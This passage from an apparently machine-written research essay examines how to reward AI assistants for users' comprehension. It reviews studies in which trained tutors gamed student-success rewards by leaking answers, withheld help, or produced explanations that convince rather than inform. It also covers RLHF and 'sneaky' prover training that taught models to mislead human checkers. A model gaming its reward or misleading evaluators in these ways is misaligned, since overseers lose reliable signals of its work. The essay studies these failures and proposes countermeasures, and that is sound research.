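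But gain is harder to measure. A new script doesn't exist before the conversation, so a pre-test can't cover it, and subtracting one short quiz score from another combines the random errors of both. As a compromise, Buçinca and colleagues trained their system on people's later test answers but gave it a rough measure of each person's initial knowledge so that it could adapt its help. When they compared versions of the system, they adjusted the final scores for pre-test results.

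If the reward is a weighted sum and every conversation in a group has the same simulated user, subtracting the user's starting comprehension score leaves the advantages unchanged, because it shifts every reward in the group by the same amount.

### Letting the weight depend on the task

One weight can't suit both a throwaway script and a payment service. A designer could set *w* to zero for an artifact that the user will soon discard, and to 0.5 for one that the user will keep and wants to understand. A cautious middle value such as 0.3 may achieve little, because A still earns a higher reward than B.

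A weighted sum penalizes poor comprehension too little when a mistake could harm other people. At *w* = 0.5, A's reward is only 0.025 lower than B's, although A's user can't answer 40% of the questions. A threshold with a gradual penalty, or a separate minimum for high-risk tasks, would be better.

The weight on comprehension can also depend on whether the user has asked for explanations or declined them, but it should be fixed in advance and be the same for every conversation in a group. Otherwise the assistant could increase its reward by persuading users to ask for explanations, since conversation A gets 1.00 if the user has declined them and 1.30 if the user has asked for them.

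The assistant also needs to know what the user wants, or it will learn one compromise for everybody. Lamb and colleagues included the total and remaining budget in the text their agents saw at every turn. The agents learned to adjust to the stated amount, including amounts not seen in training. An assistant might learn to adjust to statements like "I'll have to maintain this" or "I only need it today", although no one has tested this with comprehension.

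### Effort that improves the result

A comprehension term also changes how a designer should treat users' effort. Wu and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both subtract effort from the reward. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (also known as *Completion ≠ Collaboration*) that effort can be a productive part of the work. They describe a data analyst who receives a finished report with hundreds of lines of code, misses its incorrect assumptions, and can't think of useful follow-up questions. More effort earlier, in smaller steps, might have led to a better analysis.

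Their framework, which appeared at a 2026 conference under the title *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents*, evaluates agents and doesn't train them. It tracks how useful the collaboration has become after each round. For each task, the refinement gain is

$$G = \max_k U_k - U_{k'}$$

where *U<sub>k</sub>* is the usefulness after round *k* and *k′* is the round with the first draft. Another measure, the usability drop, compares the final result with what users would have had if they had given up after a set number of rounds without satisfactory progress.

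Shen and colleagues tried this on travel planning with simulated users. They compared two versions of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4, the second of which had an extra step for deciding when to collaborate. The two versions produced almost equally good plans, scoring 0.680 and 0.681 at their best. But when users gave up early, their plan was 21% worse than the final one with the first version and 35% worse with the second. A reward based only on the final plan would not reflect that difference.

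This experiment, however, measured usefulness by the quality of the travel plan and effort by the number of rounds, so the two shop owners would again get the same score. Shen and colleagues say usefulness should also include the knowledge users gain, but they don't test users' comprehension.

The weighted sum could fill that gap. Suppose that in conversation B the first draft passes 90% of its tests, but the owner understands only half of it. At *w* = 0.5, the reward is 1.15. Two more exchanges about the sort raise comprehension to 0.85 and the reward to 1.325, a refinement gain of 0.175. If the reward were the artifact score alone, those exchanges would add nothing to it, and an effort penalty would lower it.

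Measuring a user's highest comprehension across rounds would require a test after every round, which would interrupt real users and might teach them something. Taking the highest of several noisy scores would also overstate comprehension. A designer could instead randomly end some conversations after the first draft and others later, and test each user once.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with a measure that combines a program's pass rate with the work of checking an assistant's suggestions. Training directly on that measure would require data from real people or an accurate model of a person, and both are hard to get.

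## Training against a comprehension score: simulated users and leaked answers

When comprehension is part of the reward, an assistant could raise its score by explaining better, or by doing anything else that leads to right answers on the probe. Over thousands of practice conversations, training favours whatever raises the score most reliably, which may not be good explanation.

No project from 2026 appears to have trained a coding or writing assistant on whether its users understood the result. Zeng and colleagues came fairly close with their reply-predicting assistants, but their reward doesn't include comprehension. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes coding agents that teach developers through a separate channel, so that the lessons don't interrupt their work. It doesn't propose a way to reward the agents for what developers learn.

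The closest precedent is tutoring. Several groups have trained language models to tutor, in some cases rewarding them for what a student can do after the conversation. The models learned shortcuts that designers of assistants should expect too.

### A tutor rewarded for its student's success

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small language model to tutor mathematics. The student was another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and they chose problems that it solved between 1% and 60% of the time by itself. Tutor and student exchanged up to 16 messages. The student then attempted the problem several times with the whole dialogue still in view, while LLM judges checked whether the tutor had given away the answer and whether its guidance was helpful. The reward was

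$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{ped}} - 1)$$

where *r*<sub>sol</sub> is the share of the student's attempts that were correct, and *r*<sub>ped</sub> is 1 if every judge accepted the dialogue and 0 if any of them rejected it. A rejected dialogue therefore loses λ.

Suppose one tutor states the answer, and its student is then right 90% of the time. Another gives only hints, and its student is right 50% of the time. If λ is zero, the rewards are 0.9 and 0.5, so training favours stating the answer. If λ is 0.75, the first tutor's reward falls to 0.15 while the second's stays at 0.5, so training favours hints. The rewards are equal when λ is 0.4.

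On 500 new problems, the results followed the same pattern:

| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate | Dialogues that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| Trained on the judges' verdicts alone | 7.6 points | 3.4% |

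A developer who looked only at the solve rate would have chosen the tutor that gave away the answer in nine out of ten dialogues. Some of its leaks were indirect. It might reduce a problem to something like "2+3=?" and leave the student to finish, even if its instructions forbade this.

The penalty greatly reduced leaking, but tutors trained with λ at 1.0 and 1.25 leaked more often than the one trained at 0.75. Gains were smaller with a penalty, but that doesn't mean students learned less, because nobody knows how much of the 36.2-point gain without one came from copying.

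*ClinTutor-R1* (2025) reports that its medical tutor also learned to reveal the diagnosis early when the reward emphasised whether a group of students reached the correct diagnosis.

A tutor's measured leakage rate also depends on the judge. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, retested a tutor from the 2025 project, on which two of them had worked. With a newer judge, the tutor gave away the solution in 83% of dialogues. The model it was trained from did so in 93%, compared with 29.3% in the original test. The newer judge also counted dialogues in which the tutor left the student only trivial work, and the problems and instructions differed too, so the new figures don't refute the original result. They do show that a low leakage rate means little without the judge's definition of a leak.

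Students may also press for the answer. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) replaced an ordinary simulated student with one trained to extract solutions. For three tutor models, leakage rose from 10% to 34%, 4% to 70%, and 14% to 82%. Leakage was similarly high on programming tasks. A tutor trained only with polite simulated students may therefore leak much more to real ones.

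### What counts as a leak when the user wants the answer

A penalty for giving away the solution makes sense for a tutor, but an assistant is supposed to give the shop owner a working script. It should not, however, give away the answers to the probe.

Leaked answers are hard to separate from a good explanation. "The script sorts by date so that the newest address is stored last" is what the owner needs to know, and it is also the correct option in a question about the purpose of the sort. A judge reading the transcript can't tell whether the owner learned something from the sentence or just got a line to repeat. The judge can find out by asking a new question, such as what would go wrong if somebody added another customer list after the sort. The design of the probe therefore has to provide much of the protection against leaked answers that a leakage penalty provides when training a tutor.

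### Why a simulated user can copy

A simulated student is a language model, so if its input includes the dialogue, it can copy the tutor's answer without learning or remembering anything. A person could scroll back through the conversation too, but people skim, lose their place and forget.

Even with the dialogue hidden, a capable model can still read the artifact, so it can answer questions about the shop's ten-line script no matter what the assistant explained. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, even people found about two thirds of the planted faults in programs they had never seen.

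Suppose a simulated owner scores 95% on comprehension both after a careful explanation and after none. The comprehension term then doesn't reward the explanation, and any length penalty favors omitting it. A reward meant to encourage explanations could therefore train the assistant to stop giving them, without the designer realizing it.

### Hiding the tutor's words and changing the problem

Macina and colleagues tried to make copying useless. They built 8,671 pairs of mathematics problems. The problems in each pair have the same solution method but different numbers or a different story. The tutor helps the student with the first problem, and then the student takes a test on the second. During the test, the word "hidden" replaces everything the tutor wrote, so the student sees only its own messages.

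The student attempts the test problem 16 times without any tutoring and 16 times afterwards. The tutor's reward depends on the student's gain as a share of the largest possible gain, so a rise in success rate from 20% to 60% earns (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. If an LLM judge finds that the tutor made a factual error or gave away the solution, the tutor gets a fixed penalty instead.

The researchers then removed parts of this method one at a time, using a small tutor:

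| Version | Student's gain | Dialogues that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% |
| Without the judge's two conditions | 0.23 | 61% |
| Testing on the problem just tutored | 0.23 | 47% |

The student improved about as much in every version, whether it had worked out the solution or copied it into its own messages. Macina and colleagues conclude that their test no longer rewarded the tutor for giving away the solution, but didn't discourage it either. In a version that left the tutor's words visible, the tutor leaked the solution in only 13% of dialogues, but 40% of the dialogues were cut off early, so that figure is unreliable. They trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

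The simulated gain was also a poor measure of how well a tutor taught. Two tutors that gave away the answer in more than 80% of dialogues still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 for the competent tutors. Much of the gain apparently came from the student's own attempts during the dialogue.

Adapting this method to an assistant raises the question of what to hide. The real owner will have the script, so the simulated owner should have it too. A designer could hide the assistant's messages, give the probe, and then give the same probe to a fresh copy of the simulator that has seen only the script. The difference between the two scores estimates what the conversation added:

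| Simulated owner | Script only | Script and own messages | Credit to the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 94% | 95% | 1 point |
| Weaker model | 45% | 70% | 25 points |

These numbers are invented, but they show why the strong model is nearly useless for this purpose. The subtraction also gives an assistant less credit for its explanation when its code is unusually clear, because clear code raises the script-only score. The designer would have to reward clear code separately.

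Answers can also still leak through the simulated owner's own messages. If the assistant asks, "Can you confirm in your own words that the sort puts the newest address last?", the simulated owner will probably repeat the explanation, and that copy will remain after the original is removed. Repeating an explanation may help a person learn, but it gives a model text to consult during the test.

### Simulated users who know less

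Using a weaker model as the simulated user seems an obvious remedy. Both tutor projects used Llama-3.1-8B as the student, and Macina and colleagues prefer it because its mistakes are real rather than acted. Asking a strong model to act like a beginner works less well. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this problem "novice-to-expert drift", in which the simulated beginner gradually starts to answer like an expert. Its alternative is to remove some of the model's knowledge.

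But a weak model may not make the same mistakes as a person. It might fail to trace a loop that any programmer could follow, yet answer questions about Python's sorting rules more accurately than most shop owners could. An assistant trained with it would learn to explain whatever that model gets wrong. Using several weak models would reduce this problem, though they could all share the same gaps.

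Another option is to limit the simulated user's memory. The designer could have it write a 50-word note about the conversation, then let it see only that note during the probe. This would favour assistants that get one or two important ideas across. But people don't reliably remember the most important parts of a conversation and forget the rest, and neither tutor project tested such a limit.

A more ambitious approach models what the student knows. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks each mathematics problem into pieces of knowledge and records which pieces depend on others. The simulated student starts with only some of these pieces, and has a profile describing how active, persistent, attentive and articulate it is, and how easily it understands. After each exchange, the system updates its estimate of what the student has mastered, and the student's next message has to fit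 that estimate.

This produced more varied and somewhat more lifelike simulated students. Experts trying to tell the simulator's replies from real students' were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 63.3% and 65.3% for two older simulators and 50% for guessing.

Training also raised the tutor's score for avoiding answer leakage from 41.1 to 76.5 out of 100, and its average over eight teaching qualities from 69.1 to 84.2. The average rose by 11 to 15 points with each of three simulators, so the tutor had not merely adapted to one of them. Experienced teachers compared dialogues without knowing which tutor produced them. They preferred the trained tutor to the original model about two thirds of the time, but preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to the trained tutor.

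However, Chang and colleagues reward the tutor for a judge's ratings of the dialogue, not for the student's test results. The knowledge model makes the practice more realistic but doesn't measure comprehension. A designer could use the estimated mastery as a comprehension score, but the estimate is a software-generated guess about what an explanation achieved. The assistant will learn to mention the sort if a mention is enough to mark it as understood.

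### How the simulator changes the trained assistant

Suh and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the choice of simulator matters. They trained copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model after further training on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

The assistant trained with the role-player seemed to improve greatly, as its score from the judges rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with that simulator. The researchers then had 283 people write blog posts, creative pieces or personal statements with pairs of assistants, choosing the better reply at each turn. Participants chose this assistant over the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from no improvement, and chose the assistant trained with the other simulator over the untrained one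 58.1% of the time.

Using a larger model as the role-player didn't reliably help. Giving the role-player varied personalities helped on a benchmark of real requests but still left a gap. Increasing the size of the simulator trained on real messages improved the resulting assistants. This suggests that data about people matters more for a simulator than general ability, and that for comprehension, greater ability could be harmful.

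On the same benchmark, the choice between the role-player and the simulator trained on real messages made no significant difference for coding or mathematics. Suh and colleagues think this is because these tasks have right answers, and reaching them depends mainly on the assistant's problem-solving. If the reward included a comprehension term, success at coding would also depend on the conversation, so the choice of simulator could matter there.

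People's preferences in this study are not evidence of what they understood. A simulator trained on real messages learns only what users type, and someone who misunderstands a script may well write "great, thanks". To imitate comprehension, the simulator would also need real users' answers to comprehension probes, including the wrong ones.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UserLM-R1*, argue that existing simulators also give in too easily, and test them with tactics such as false urgency and appeals to effort already spent. They trained a simulator to reason about its own goals before replying, which made it better at resisting. An assistant that practises with a simulator that gives in easily might learn that it can end the discussion by saying "so that's all clear now".

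A designer can also train the simulator to seem more realistic, but *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) warns that if language models score the realism, the simulator may learn to exploit their errors. It is better to check that the simulator reproduces results from real people, such as the students' lower scores with the agent than with the chatbot in the web-game task. If the simulator scores 98% with both, it is unsuitable for training an assistant for comprehension.

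### Tests on real learners

Neither Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues nor Macina and colleagues tested their tutors on people. Teachers judged Chang and colleagues' tutor, but they compared dialogues rather than what students had learned. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) audited studies of LLM tutors and found that many evaluated teaching quality but far fewer measured human learning, especially on new problems or after a delay. The human studies they found suggest that LLM tutors can help, depending on how the tutoring is structured, how engaged the students are, and how researchers measure learning.

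The best result with real students comes from a system that learned to choose practice problems rather than to write the tutor's replies. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month Python course in ten high schools in Taipei. Students had a chatbot tutor, and a reinforcement learning algorithm chose each student's next practice problem. In a randomised comparison with a fixed sequence of problems, the algorithm's choices raised scores on a final exam taken without AI by 0.15 standard deviations.

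The algorithm chose the order of the problems, not what the tutor said, so it had little opportunity to leak answers. The result is therefore encouraging for reinforcement learning in education, but a weak precedent for training an assistant's explanations. It does suggest that a safer start would be to train the choice of when to offer an explanation or which part of the artifact to explain, and leave the wording to a model that isn't being trained.

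### Shortcuts that would also work on real users

A perfect simulator would still leave the assistant with ways to raise the score that don't depend on flaws in the simulation.

#### Coaching for expected questions

Even if software writes the questions after the conversation ends, the assistant can learn what kinds of questions to expect. If every question about a data script concerns sorting, the assistant will learn to explain sorting and neglect other behavior, such as what happens to blank addresses. The Explanation Gate trial showed how this could happen, since its questions and planted bug concerned the same mechanism.

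Coaching is harmful only if the questions leave out something the owner may need to know. Otherwise, preparing the owner for them is good teaching. The countermeasure is therefore to use many varied questions and keep some types out of training. If scores rise on the types used in training but not on the others, the assistant is coaching.

#### Making the artifact trivial

Conversation C illustrated how an assistant can raise comprehension by writing a much simpler script that leaves things out. A minimum artifact score prevents this only if hidden tests cover the whole request. Subtracting the script-only score, as suggested above, also helps, because a trivial script is easy to understand without any conversation.

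A more thorough solution is to finish the artifact before training the explanation. One model writes the script, and a second explains it but can't change it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) does something similar in mathematics by training one model to rewrite another's solutions so they are easier to check. The solutions became easier to follow without becoming less accurate, although the project had not yet measured this with people. For an assistant, the drawback is that the model writing the script would not be rewarded for making it understandable.

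#### Withholding help

People usually understand code better when they write it themselves, so an assistant could raise comprehension by doing less. Macina and colleagues' largest tutor moved in this direction. Explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9% of its teaching moves and supplied answers from 15.5% to 2.2%, while requests that the student justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. This is desirable in a tutor, but it would infuriate a shop owner who needs a script by the afternoon.

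Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help the user. When Zeng and colleagues encouraged their assistant to ask more questions, its task score fell in mathematics, coding and writing. In the 2025 tutoring tests, LearnLM 2.0 Flash, one of Google's specialised tutors, leaked the answer in fewer than 1% of dialogues but raised the student's solve rate by only 4.3 points.

The countermeasure is to penalise unfinished work and time taken from the user. When Chang and colleagues penalised long dialogues, their tutor's average dialogue fell from 15 rounds to 6.9. Its average score rose slightly, but its score for guiding students with questions fell from 93.3 to 88.6. An assistant should also hand over the work immediately if the user has declined an explanation.

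#### Neglecting what helps later

Training doesn't reward benefits that appear after the test. Macina and colleagues found that their tutor completely stopped asking students to work independently. They attribute this to the fact that each training dialogue covered only one problem, while the benefits of independent work appear over several. Similarly, an assistant might stop writing notes that would help the owner repair the script in six months, because a probe five minutes later wouldn't measure that benefit.

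Delayed tests are a limited countermeasure with simulated users, which don't forget anything over a month. The designer can remove the conversation from a simulated user's memory and leave it with the script and any notes. This tests whether the notes are useful, but measuring what people remember requires real users.

### Explanations that only convince

The most worrying shortcut is an explanation that makes users confident without helping them judge the work. Such an explanation inflates users' ratings of their own understanding, and it could also raise scores on a poorly designed probe. For example, if a probe asks users to check only correct artifacts, a user who trusts everything will get every answer right.

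Research on training models to be checkable began with a more hopeful result. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a large model write solutions to school mathematics problems and trained a smaller model to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The large model received a higher reward for correct solutions that the small model accepted when it was in a "helpful" role, and for wrong solutions that the small model accepted when it was in a "sneaky" role. The researchers alternated between training the two models.

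As training went on, people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions a small model could check were also easier for people to check. Their result is the best evidence here that training against a model can improve people's ability to *verify*, but it also shows that nearly the same training can make errors harder to spot. The checkable solutions were less accurate than those of a model trained only to be correct, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

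Two months later, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary training alone could have the harmful effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for output that people approve of, usually as predicted by another model. After such training, people accepted wrong answers about a long story 24 percentage points more often, and wrong programs 18 points more often, though the models had barely become more accurate. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests. After training, it wrote less readable programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but still contained errors.

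Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on these numbers in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true. They fixed these problems and retrained in one setting, using a newer model. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of the original effect.

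They did not repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming tasks had also been cut short. They still think that rewarding approval can encourage models to mislead. Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore weak evidence of how large the effect is in normal training, but better evidence of what happens when the grader lacks the facts. A judge that grades users' explanations without access to the script or a reliable answer key would also lack the facts.

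*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's justification helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The justification did not help in a small study of 19 students judging answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification.

Zhu and colleagues then followed two small models through their training, using language models as readers. The small models became much more accurate, but their justifications became no more useful for catching errors. For one model, the researchers looked at wrong answers to school mathematics problems that readers had accepted as correct when shown only the answer. When readers also saw the justification, they caught 72% of these errors before the model was trained on preferred responses, and 60% afterwards.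 The researchers suggest that more fluent writing hid signs of errors. Changing the style or adding expressions of uncertainty didn't help readers, but adding information did, for example by comparing the solution with other attempts and pointing out where they disagreed.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for how much it changed a listener's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. The most effective remedy combined guidance on acceptable strategies, a better starting model, and a reward that took account of how the model persuaded people.

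The most useful countermeasure for a comprehension reward is to give some users a faulty artifact. Suppose half the scripts in a test contain a planted error, and the user has to say which ones are safe to use. Someone who accepts every script scores 50%, however confident they feel. The designer can also ask users how sure they are of each answer. The assistant is learning to reassure users if their confidence rises from 60% to 85% during training while their accuracy stays at 60%.

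### Audits with real users

All these countermeasures depend on the designer anticipating the shortcut, but an audit with real users can catch others. At regular points in training, the designer would give the current assistant and an earlier version to randomly chosen groups of people, then compare how well the groups answer questions that never appear in the reward. If simulated users' scores have risen from 60% to 85% but real users' scores only from 60% to 62%, further training against the simulator is probably pointless, even if simulated users' scores are still rising.

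With 100 people per version and 12 questions each, an audit could reliably detect a gain of six percentage points or more, but not a gain of two. The audit could also include the delayed repair task suggested earlier. Its results would arrive too late to guide most training runs, but a developer could use them to block the release of an assistant whose users had learned only to pass the immediate test.

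The audit has to stay separate from training. If a developer runs it on 20 versions and releases the one that scores highest, part of that version's lead will be luck, and over time the developer will be selecting assistants that do well on those particular questions. A final audit with new people and new questions would give a fairer estimate.
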